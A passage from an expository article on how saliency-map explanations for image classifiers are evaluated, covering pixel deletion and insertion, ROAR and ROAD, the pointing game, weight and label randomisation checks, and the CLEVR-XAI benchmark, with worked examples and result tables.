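Picard and colleagues prove that this happens even in a linear model. The earlier example f = 2a + b shows why. At the values used there, setting an input to zero lowers the output more for b, so a map should rank b first. But if the tester adds the same amount of noise to either input, the output changes twice as much for a as for b. They prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion are optimal when the filling is zero, and that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the tester adds uniform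 noise. By picking a filling, a tester therefore also picks, perhaps without noticing, what a map must measure to score well.

Insertion gave a steadier ranking, but Picard and colleagues think it did so for a bad reason. About 80% of an insertion score comes from pictures far from the training data, whereas 80% of a deletion score comes from pictures close to it. Insertion starts with an unnatural picture, so the best-scoring maps are those that make it look natural again in the fewest steps.

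*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a similar reason, since deletion starts with the real photograph. It also found that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. This would explain why RISE, whose maps are spread out, leads on insertion while the paper's own method leads on deletion. Neither result is much evidence about which map is more faithful.

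### Retraining on the damaged pictures

Hooker and colleagues' solution was to let the network get used to the damage. Their benchmark, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), works like this:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training picture and every test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures, and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
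4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

If a method finds the important pixels, a new network trained on images with those pixels filled in should do badly. The filling itself should no longer confuse the network, which has seen it throughout training.

To check the idea, they made artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, removing features in that order lowered accuracy quickly, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features, which is the correct result.

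They then ran ROAR on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), training five networks for each setting. They tested 18 ways of scoring pixels, all built on the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. For comparison, they also removed pixels chosen at random or by a Sobel filter, which finds edges without using the network. The table gives the percentage accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed. Lower accuracy indicates a better scoring method.

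| How the pixels were chosen | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

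Neither the three base methods nor ordinary SmoothGrad beat random choice here. On Birdsnap, the new networks still reached 65.02% accuracy with the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest, using plain gradients, removed. Only two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why these two work so well.

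The result became a standard argument against the popular methods, but it needs qualifying. Hooker and colleagues write that the base methods do worse than random choice at every level of removal, yet their detailed results contain an exception. When only 10% of the pixels were removed, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three collections. On Birdsnap, for example, accuracy fell to 58.47%, against 60.11% for random removal. This matters because people mostly look at the brightest part of a saliency map.

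The result also depends on the sign of the scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, so a pixel with a large negative gradient counted as one of the least important. When they squared the scores, which removes the sign, the base methods did slightly better than random. The gradient method that did worse than random choice therefore differed slightly from Simonyan and colleagues' 2013 method, which uses absolute values.

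ROAR can also give a bad result to a correct map. Suppose a network recognises cows only by the grass around them. ROAR paints over the grass that a correct map marks and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the cow instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the map appears to have failed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one being explained, and that accuracy may hold up until every redundant feature is gone. They recommend testing at several levels of removal to find the point at which the last one is removed. This helps little here, because a correct map for the original network gives the cow a score near zero. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset than a measure for one particular model.

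ROAR also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods at five levels of removal, with three repetitions each. That was too many for ImageNet, so it used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. When Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation chose the pixels to remove, accuracy didn't drop until 70% were gone. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved its result to about the level of Grad-CAM. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so ROAR must partly measure the shape of the removed region.

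### When the hole gives away the class

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies a more serious problem with shape. For example, if a network has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a good saliency map marks the object, and ROAR covers the object with a flat patch. The retrained network can then answer from the position of the patch, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad result.

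To see how much this matters on real pictures, they trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10 pictures. The masks are black-and-white images that show which pixels a method selected, without the picture's colours or textures. With some masks, the network's accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

Rong and colleagues describe the leak with information theory, where mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. In words, their equation is:

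class information in the altered picture = information in the remaining pixels + information in the mask − correction

ROAR is supposed to measure only the information in the remaining pixels. The correction can cancel the information in the mask, but the correction vanishes if a network can detect from the altered picture which pixels are missing. This is easy when the missing pixels are filled with a constant value. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to spot the replaced pixels, and it made almost no mistakes.

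They fix this by making the filled-in pixels hard to spot. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 to each of the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, their values become unknowns in the same set of linear equations, which a computer solves all at once. They then add a little random noise to hide the regular pattern.

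They judged the repair by removing pixels in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly in the first order and slowly in the second, so both orders should rank the methods similarly. With a constant filling, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With the new filling, it rose to 0.61. The change was largest for SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, which had been the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other. It now came first in both, so the leak may have contributed to SmoothGrad's poor results in ROAR.

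The new filling also makes retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 in the two orders, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a constant filling. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the result Remove and Debias (ROAD). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

ROAD is a clear improvement, but agreement between two orders doesn't prove that either ranking is right, since they could share a bias. Rong and colleagues also report that some inconsistencies remain. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that the method works only for images, because it depends on neighbouring pixels having similar values.

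### Pointing at the object

Localisation tests compare the saliency map with a box or outline that people have drawn around the object. They leave both the picture and the network unchanged, so they avoid the problems caused by filling in removed pixels.

The simplest of these is the pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). The tester finds the highest point on the map for a class and counts a hit if that point is on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. The score is the share of hits for each class, averaged over the classes.

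A pointing score means little unless it is compared with the score of a rule that ignores the network and always points at the centre of the picture. On VOC07, a collection of 4,952 test photographs, this rule scored 69.5%. Photographers often put their subject in the middle, and a large subject is hard to miss. LRP scored slightly less than the centre rule with one of the networks, at 68.1%. The paper therefore also reports scores for difficult pictures, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the area and another kind of object is present. On these pictures, the centre rule scored 42.6%, while the best method, a version of Excitation Backprop, scored 72.3% with the network that suited it best.

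Other tests measure how well the map matches the whole object. The tester keeps the part of the map above some threshold, draws the tightest box around it, and compares this with the annotators' box. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a value of at least 0.5 usually counts as correct. If a network recognises dogs by their heads, and the head fills a quarter of the dog's box, a perfect map of the head scores 0.25 and fails.

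Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that this measure favours maps that cover the whole object, although a network may need only part of it. The method that won the pointing game had an error rate of 57.0% on the box test, compared with 38.7% for the plain version of Excitation Backprop, which it had beaten at pointing, presumably because its maps concentrate on a few distinctive parts of the object.

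All localisation tests assume that a well-trained network recognises an object from the object itself. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) calls this a natural assumption. But it fails for any network that relies on the background, like the one that recognised cows by the grass. Relying on the background is not necessarily a mistake. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road, where the road is real evidence for the car. Arras and colleagues cite earlier research in which a network labelled an empty green landscape as a herd of sheep, although the image contained no sheep for a map to highlight.

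The paper that introduced the pointing game shows how easily people can misread such a result. In one photograph, the map for "sink" peaked on the tap. The paper lists this as a failure and explains that taps and sinks often appear together. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the map correctly showed what the network was using.

According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), deletion and insertion scores don't measure whether a map distinguishes one class from a similar one. Localisation tests can measure this, because in a photograph of a cat beside a dog, a map that peaks at the same spot for both classes must miss at least one animal.

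### What a good score still shows

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a good insertion score as evidence that the restored pixels are enough to produce the output, given the fill used for the missing pixels and the order in which pixels were restored. The score does not show how the network computes that output, and the network may reach the same answer through a different computation when it processes an altered picture.

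Removing the least relevant pixels first can give stronger evidence. Damage to a picture usually lowers the class probability, so if the probability stays high after most of the picture has gone, the missing pixels were probably not needed, though Petsiuk and colleagues' balloon shows there are exceptions. Trędowicz and colleagues include this test in their evaluation of SEAMS, removing up to 90% of the pixels, and also run ROAD in both orders. A method that does no better than random removal under several fillings is seriously flawed as a ranking of pixels, even if nobody knows the correct ranking.

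Scores are harder to compare across papers because the same name can cover different tests. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues filled the removed regions with a constant value because blurring small regions had little effect. *FRInGe* (2026) cites their protocol but uses a blurred picture for both deletion and insertion. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that results also depend on the size of the removed regions and on whether the tester records the probability of the predicted class or the correct one.

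Tests of models that write text involve even more choices. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to a model that answers questions about pictures. It measures how likely the model's own answer remains when 5%, 15% or 30% of the pixels change.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) averages results over black, average-coloured and blurred fillings, which makes them depend less on any single filling. The average can still hide that a method does well with one filling and badly with another.

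Picard and colleagues instead looked for a filling that removes information without producing pictures too unlike the training data. None of the existing fillings they tested did both, and even pictures made entirely of filling often led the network to predict some class with confidence. They therefore generated a filling for each network by searching for an image that produces almost no activity in the layer before the output. This filling balances the two goals better than the existing ones, but different networks are no longer tested on the same altered pictures.

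Some researchers now build methods to score well on these tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, and measures faithfulness mainly by the insertion score minus the deletion score. For the invented maps above, this gives 0.40 for map A and −0.10 for map B. A high score shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score from a method designed without the test in mind. The paper also reports the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class, and how much the maps change when someone adds noise to the picture or scrambles the network's weights.

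## What did the randomisation tests of 2018 show?

Testers compute most proxy metrics by damaging the picture and recording what the network does. In a randomisation test, they damage the network instead and check how the saliency map changes. If the map stays the same after they replace everything the network learned with random numbers, it can't be showing what the network learned. Testers can run this test without knowing the correct map.

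Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported in "Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values" (2018) that networks with random weights produced saliency maps much like those of trained networks. The researchers guessed that the lower layers dominate the maps and that a network's architecture largely determines what those layers respond to. Later that year they expanded this workshop paper into "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", which made the tests widely known.

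### Scrambling the weights and the labels

The team scrambled weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they started at the output layer and worked towards the input, replacing one more layer's weights with random numbers at each step. In a three-layer network, this means scrambling layer 3, then layers 3 and 2, then all three. In layer-by-layer randomisation, they scrambled only one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else, to see how much a map depended on that layer.

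They also shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it gave the assigned label for over 95% of those pictures. Because the shuffled labels were unrelated to the pictures, the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than chance on new pictures. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

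The team tested Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutional layers, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small grey pictures of clothing in Fashion MNIST. The label tests used only these two networks. The team also tested an Inception v4 network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays.

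The team compared the maps by eye and with four measures of similarity:

- Rank correlation with absolute values orders the pixels by the size of their scores and compares the two orders. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.
- Rank correlation without absolute values does the same but keeps the signs.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows of the two maps.
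- The last measure summarises the directions of the edges in each part of a map, as a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), and correlates the two summaries.

Ignoring the signs of the scores can greatly change the correlation. If three pixels score 3, −2 and 1 before scrambling and −3, 2 and −1 after it, the correlation is 1 with absolute values and −1 with signed values.

The team used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, because both suit natural photographs. They also compared real maps with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.005 of zero, so a high similarity meant that two maps did resemble each other.

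### Which maps changed

| Method | Effect of scrambling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed greatly | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed greatly | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | The map changed greatly but still showed noisy edges | Usually counted as a pass |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The outline of the object stayed visible, but the signs changed | Disputed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map barely changed | Fail |

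The clearest failure was on the X-ray network. The team replaced all of the trained network's weights with random numbers, and the new guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the original. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so it failed too.

Sources count the passes differently. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two methods fully passed, while *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, also gives SmoothGrad a pass. One reason is that measuring the maps and comparing them by eye can give different results. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* notes that some measures separated the maps from before and after scrambling even when the maps looked very similar. It also reports that, for a handwritten zero, most methods produced much the same map whether the network had learned from real or shuffled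 labels.

Integrated Gradients is one example of how this can happen. With a black baseline, its score for a pixel is the pixel's brightness times an average gradient. A black pixel scores zero whatever the network does, and a bright one tends to get a large score, positive or negative. The team multiplied pictures by random numbers in place of gradients, and the pictures were still recognisable. Scrambling the weights therefore changes which pixels count for or against a class, but a map that displays only the size of the scores still looks like the object.

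### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector, such as the Sobel filter from the ROAR comparison, marks places where brightness changes sharply. It doesn't use the network, so scrambling the network can't change its output. The team placed edge drawings beside saliency maps, and some of the maps looked very similar to the drawings. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird by its shape, but an edge detector would have drawn the same outline.

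The team used a tiny network to explain how edges can appear in a saliency map without any learning. The network applies one filter across the picture, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. A single row of pixels can show the effect. Suppose the filter computes 3 times a pixel minus 2 times its right-hand neighbour, and the values at both ends of the row repeat beyond it.

| Pixel value | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
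|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter result before the rectifier | 2 | 2 | −4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient of the output | 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A pixel affects the output through its own filter result, with weight 3, and through its left-hand neighbour's, with weight −2. In a flat area both results are positive, so the gradient is 3 − 2 = 1. At the edge one result is negative and the rectifier sets it to zero, so the gradient is −2 on one side and 3 on the other. The edge therefore stands out in the gradient even though the weights are arbitrary.

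This shows that convolution and a rectifier can be enough to produce an edge drawing. The team only suggested that something similar may happen in deep networks, though the plain gradient map there changed greatly under scrambling.

### How guided backpropagation recovers the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already explained why guided backpropagation in particular depends so little on training. They proved that in a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and enough filters, the guided backpropagation map approximates the input image, whichever class the user chooses.

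A filter's response to a patch is the sum of each pixel multiplied by its weight. For a patch of two pixels, (1, 0), the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) give responses of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the rectifier sets the last two to zero. The average of the two filters that responded is (1, 0), which is the patch itself. With many random filters the same thing happens for any patch, because the filters that respond to it share only the direction of the patch and their other components average out.

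The gradient multiplies each responding filter by the weight that connects it to the class score. In a random network these weights are negative as often as positive, so the filters largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the remaining filters can't cancel one another and the image stays visible in the saliency map.

Deconvnet also discards negative signals, but it includes filters that didn't respond to the patch, so without pooling it produces noise as well. Max pooling mostly selects filters that did respond, so the theory predicts that adding a pooling layer will make Deconvnet recover the picture too. Nie and colleagues found this with a photograph of a cat. They also tried a network without convolution, in which every neuron connects to every pixel. Even guided backpropagation gave noise there, because such a network would need far more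 neurons to recover a picture.

The proof covers only random weights. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues give an approximate argument that guided backpropagation recovers parts of the image. The trained filters determine which parts it recovers, and they tend to remove patches without edges, for example. This filtering is nearly the same for every class.

Their experiments support this. When they kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16, a common image classifier, but left its final layers random, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 ImageNet pictures, gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed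 much more than guided backpropagation maps did.

The case against guided backpropagation is stronger than it would be from the randomisation tests alone, because we also know how the method produces a clear picture from an untrained network.

### Signs and black pixels

Integrated Gradients has a better defence. In their reply to the workshop paper, *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, traced the paper's MNIST result for the method to two choices in the analysis.

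The results of the 2018 randomisation tests depended partly on the use of absolute values. When the tests kept the signs of the saliency values, the rank correlation between the original network's maps and the scrambled network's maps fell to 0 as the scrambling progressed.

The other was the inclusion of black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score exactly zero for every network. Shared zeros raise the rank correlation of unsigned scores. In a simulation with random positive numbers, the correlation exceeded 0.8 when half of the positions were zero in both lists. Without the black pixels, the correlation between the unsigned maps fell to about 0.4 as soon as Sundararajan and Taly scrambled the output layer. Two maps made by multiplying the same picture by different random numbers have an average correlation of 0.424, so the remaining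 correlation came from the shared picture.

They add that the total of the scores also approaches zero as the network is scrambled, because the total follows the class score. Stretching the map's values to fill the range from black to white hides this.

Adebayo and colleagues say that their longer paper addresses these concerns, and it does report the rank correlation with and without absolute values. The two sides disagree less than it seems. The signed scores of Integrated Gradients change when the weights do, but an unsigned map can hide that change from the viewer. Sundararajan and Taly accept that displays need more work, since people look at the pictures, not the numbers. They also say that their reply doesn't show that the method is trustworthy.

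### Does the task decide the outcome?

An MNIST picture contains a digit and nothing else. A map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight the digit simply because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this a form of confounding, since the task determines both what the network learns and which pictures the tester uses. They propose averaging over several tasks:

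effect on the map for picture x = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, M_t is the network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of the task given the picture. If all the tasks are ordinary, this is the original weight test.

They then built tasks in which trained and random networks should rely on different things. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one photograph came from a particular group of five classes, and its label was the correct one. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random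 network.

So guided backpropagation can pass a randomisation test. The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, and the network for the paired photographs was only about 77% accurate, but the maps do show that the method isn't completely independent of training. This can still fit the account of Nie and colleagues. If trained filters determine which parts of the picture appear in the map, a network that has learned to ignore baboons may have filters that remove them. The map would then depend on training and still be nearly the same for every class.

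The task can't fully explain the original failure either, because the plain gradient did change on the same tasks. Yona and Greenfeld concede that their version of the test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between methods.

The results also depend on the kind of network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and smoothed versions of both on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored by eye how much the maps changed. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5.

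Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, scrambling produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which kept SSIM high. Padmanabhan and colleagues used only 15 pictures, and they count every method as passing in one place but describe Faster R-CNN as a failure in another. Their study is better evidence that results don't carry over between networks than it is about any one method.

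### Noise, and layers that stay intact

Some researchers not only passed or failed methods but also ranked them by how much their maps changed. Binder, Weber and colleagues object to this practice in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Most of them had helped to invent LRP, which does badly in such rankings, but their arguments can be checked independently.

Binder and colleagues started from a contradiction between two tests. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed less under scrambling than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Yet guided backpropagation and LRP did much better than the other three when the team replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture with blurred patches. The team acknowledges that the second test shares the weaknesses of other removal tests.

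Noise explains part of the contradiction. One factor in the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB measures how far two maps vary together within a small window, σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each varies on its own, and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, σ_AB is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that outputs pure noise would therefore get a nearly perfect result. The 2018 team's own comparison with noise, which gave similarities close to zero, points the same way. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so some of the change that earns them a good result may have nothing to do with the network's weights.

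The order of scrambling explains another part. Cascading randomisation starts at the top, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, and a faithful map must leave it blank before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to stay important after scrambling. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into a scrambled layer, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. The weaker group contributes more than the stronger one only about 3% of the time, according to a formula derived by Binder and colleagues.

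Some networks have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. In one such network, ResNet-34, scrambling a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with their old values. Since the network was still doing much the same thing, a faithful saliency map should have changed little.

These arguments apply to partly scrambled networks, so they can't explain why guided backpropagation gave nearly the same X-ray map when all the weights were random. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a map should respond to a change in the model. They conclude that the similarity score can show whether scrambling has an effect, but can't be used to rank two methods that both pass.

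### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the weight test. They recommend scrambling the layers from the bottom up, or comparing maps only after scrambling every layer, so that trained lower layers can't affect the result.

Their Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) deals with noise by averaging each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the picture, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing them. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, this made the gradient methods look considerably less sensitive to scrambling but barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise had exaggerated the differences but did not account for most of the gap.

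Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of pixels altogether. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy of the bins, a number that is low if most scores fall in a few bins and high if they are spread evenly. The result is the relative rise in entropy after complete scrambling:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If a map's scores are spread evenly over two bins before scrambling and four after, the entropy doubles and the result is 1. A method that always outputs the same kind of noise gets about 0, so it no longer looks good. But the bins don't record where in the picture the scores lie. If the high scores moved from a dog's head to the grass and the mixture of high and low scores stayed the same, the result would also be 0.

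### What follows from a pass or a failure

A clear failure rules a method out for certain uses. If a map stays the same when the weights are random, it can't help anyone find faults in the model. If it stays the same when the labels are shuffled, it can't explain what the model learned about the relation between pictures and labels. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of a mammogram, where a map can't show the reason for a real diagnosis if it would look the same for a network trained on random ones.

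Failing a randomisation test counts against a method only if the failure is real. To check this, the tester should keep the signs of the scores, confirm that the network's output changed, and try more than one task. Guided backpropagation fails even with completely random weights, and there is a theory of why. The evidence against Integrated Gradients depends largely on how people display the scores.

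A pass establishes much less. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A program could add up all the weights of a network, use the total to seed a random number generator, and display the resulting noise as a saliency map. Any change to the weights would change the map completely, so the program would pass, but its maps would explain nothing. The plain gradient, a less extreme case, passed in 2018, but in the same year its signed scores did worse than random choice in most of the ROAR results. Passing still became a selling point, as in the title of *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019).

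Yona and Greenfeld's tasks allow a stricter test. A network can name the shape beside a digit with 99% accuracy only if it uses the shape, so a tester can check whether the map highlights the right object as well as whether the map changes.

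## How can a benchmark know the right explanation?

Yona and Greenfeld's digits with added shapes come close to a ground-truth benchmark, in which the tester already knows which parts of the image matter. Lee (2025) writes in *XAI-Units* that when methods conflict, it is often hard to tell which explanation is more suitable without ground truth or detailed knowledge of the model's inner workings. Benchmark designers have tried to supply both. Some control the images so that only one part can help with the task. Others control the network so that some parts of the image cannot affect the output, or so that every step of the calculation is known.

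### A question that picks out an object

CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, uses computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question about it, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. Researchers call this task visual question answering.

The question determines which object matters. If someone asks about a purple cylinder in the same picture, the answer depends on a different object, and a correct saliency map should highlight that object instead. A photograph with one large object in the middle can't test this. The pictures in CLEVR-XAI contain 3 to 10 objects at random positions, often close together or partly hidden behind one another.

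Arras and colleagues drew each scene a second time, with the lights off and a different colour for every object, to get exact outlines. From this they made a mask of the pixels belonging to the object that the question is about. The background is the same grey surface in every picture, so it should not help answer the question.

There are 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones. A simple question asks for the colour, shape, size or material of one object, and the mask covers that object. Complex questions ask the network to count objects, compare them or find them by their position, so it is less clear which objects the mask should include.

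To answer a question about the objects that are the same size as a shiny sphere, a network may need only the sphere, or the other objects of that size too, or all the shiny objects, since it had to find the sphere among them. CLEVR computes each correct answer with a short program, and Arras and colleagues collect the objects that the program handles at its various steps instead of choosing one of these sets. For one picture with a small brown sphere, this gives four masks.

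| Mask | Objects it contains |
|---|---|
| Unique | The small brown sphere |
| Unique first-non-empty | The sphere and the other small objects |
| Union | All of these and a large shiny cylinder |
| All objects | Everything except the background |

Arras and colleagues found that the methods ranked in largely the same order whichever mask was used, which suggests that the choice of mask doesn't matter much for comparing them.

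### Scoring a map against a mask

They introduced two measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the mask:

mass accuracy = sum of scores inside the mask / sum of all scores

Relevance rank accuracy ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. If the mask has K pixels, the tester takes the K highest-scoring pixels in the picture and counts how many are in the mask:

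rank accuracy = number of the top K pixels inside the mask / K

Suppose a picture has ten pixels and the mask covers two of them, which score 5 and 1. The eight pixels outside score 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The scores add up to 10, so the mass accuracy is 6/10 = 0.6. The two highest scores are 5 and 2, and only the 5 is in the mask, so the rank accuracy is 1/2 = 0.5. A map with the same score everywhere would have a mass accuracy of 0.2, because the mask covers a fifth of the picture. The same mass accuracy is therefore more impressive for a small object than for a large one.

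A single extreme pixel can greatly distort the mass accuracy. Changing the score of 2 outside the mask to 20 would lower the mass accuracy to 6/28, or about 0.21, but leave the rank accuracy at 0.5.

Arras and colleagues objected that intersection over union requires a map to fill the whole object, so they designed both measures to avoid this requirement. Mass accuracy does avoid it, since a map that puts its entire score on one pixel of the mask gets 1. But rank accuracy can reach 1 only if every pixel in the mask outranks every pixel outside it, so it still penalises a correct map for a network that uses only part of the object.

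Both measures also need one positive score per pixel, but most methods produce three, one per colour channel, and some are negative. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three scores and reported the best one for each method. For mass accuracy, the best ways involved squaring the scores, which gives large scores more weight. In the ten-pixel example, squaring raises the mass accuracy from 0.6 to 26/31, or about 0.84, without changing the order of the pixels. High mass accuracies in the results may therefore be partly due to the squaring.

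### LRP first, Grad-CAM last

The network in the test is a Relation Network, which takes the question into account when it compares pairs of positions in the picture. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. Arras and colleagues compared ten methods, using only the questions the network answered correctly. The table has eleven rows because they list Excitation Backprop, a version of LRP, separately. The scores are averages over the simple questions.

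| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
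| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The last column shows what kind of mistakes the methods make. Integrated Gradients put 97% of its total score on objects but only 71% on the right one, so nearly all of the misplaced score was on other objects. The plain gradient put about a third of its score on the empty background.

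Grad-CAM did badly on every mask. Arras and colleagues attribute this to averaging the gradient over all positions, which dilutes the information about where the evidence lies. Object size also matters, since Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 for targets of more than 1,000 pixels.

The ranking compares the methods at their best, and they may do worse in ordinary use. Arras and colleagues tried several settings for each method on the simple questions and reported the best result on those same questions. They acknowledge that a user normally has no benchmark for choosing the settings. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures with its usual black baseline, but 0.71 and 0.53 with a uniform grey baseline, the average colour of the training pictures. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors suggest. LRP, which Samek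 helped to invent, came first with the αβ-rule (α = 1, β = 0) in the hidden layers and a special rule for the pixels, but did very poorly with the ε-rule in every layer.

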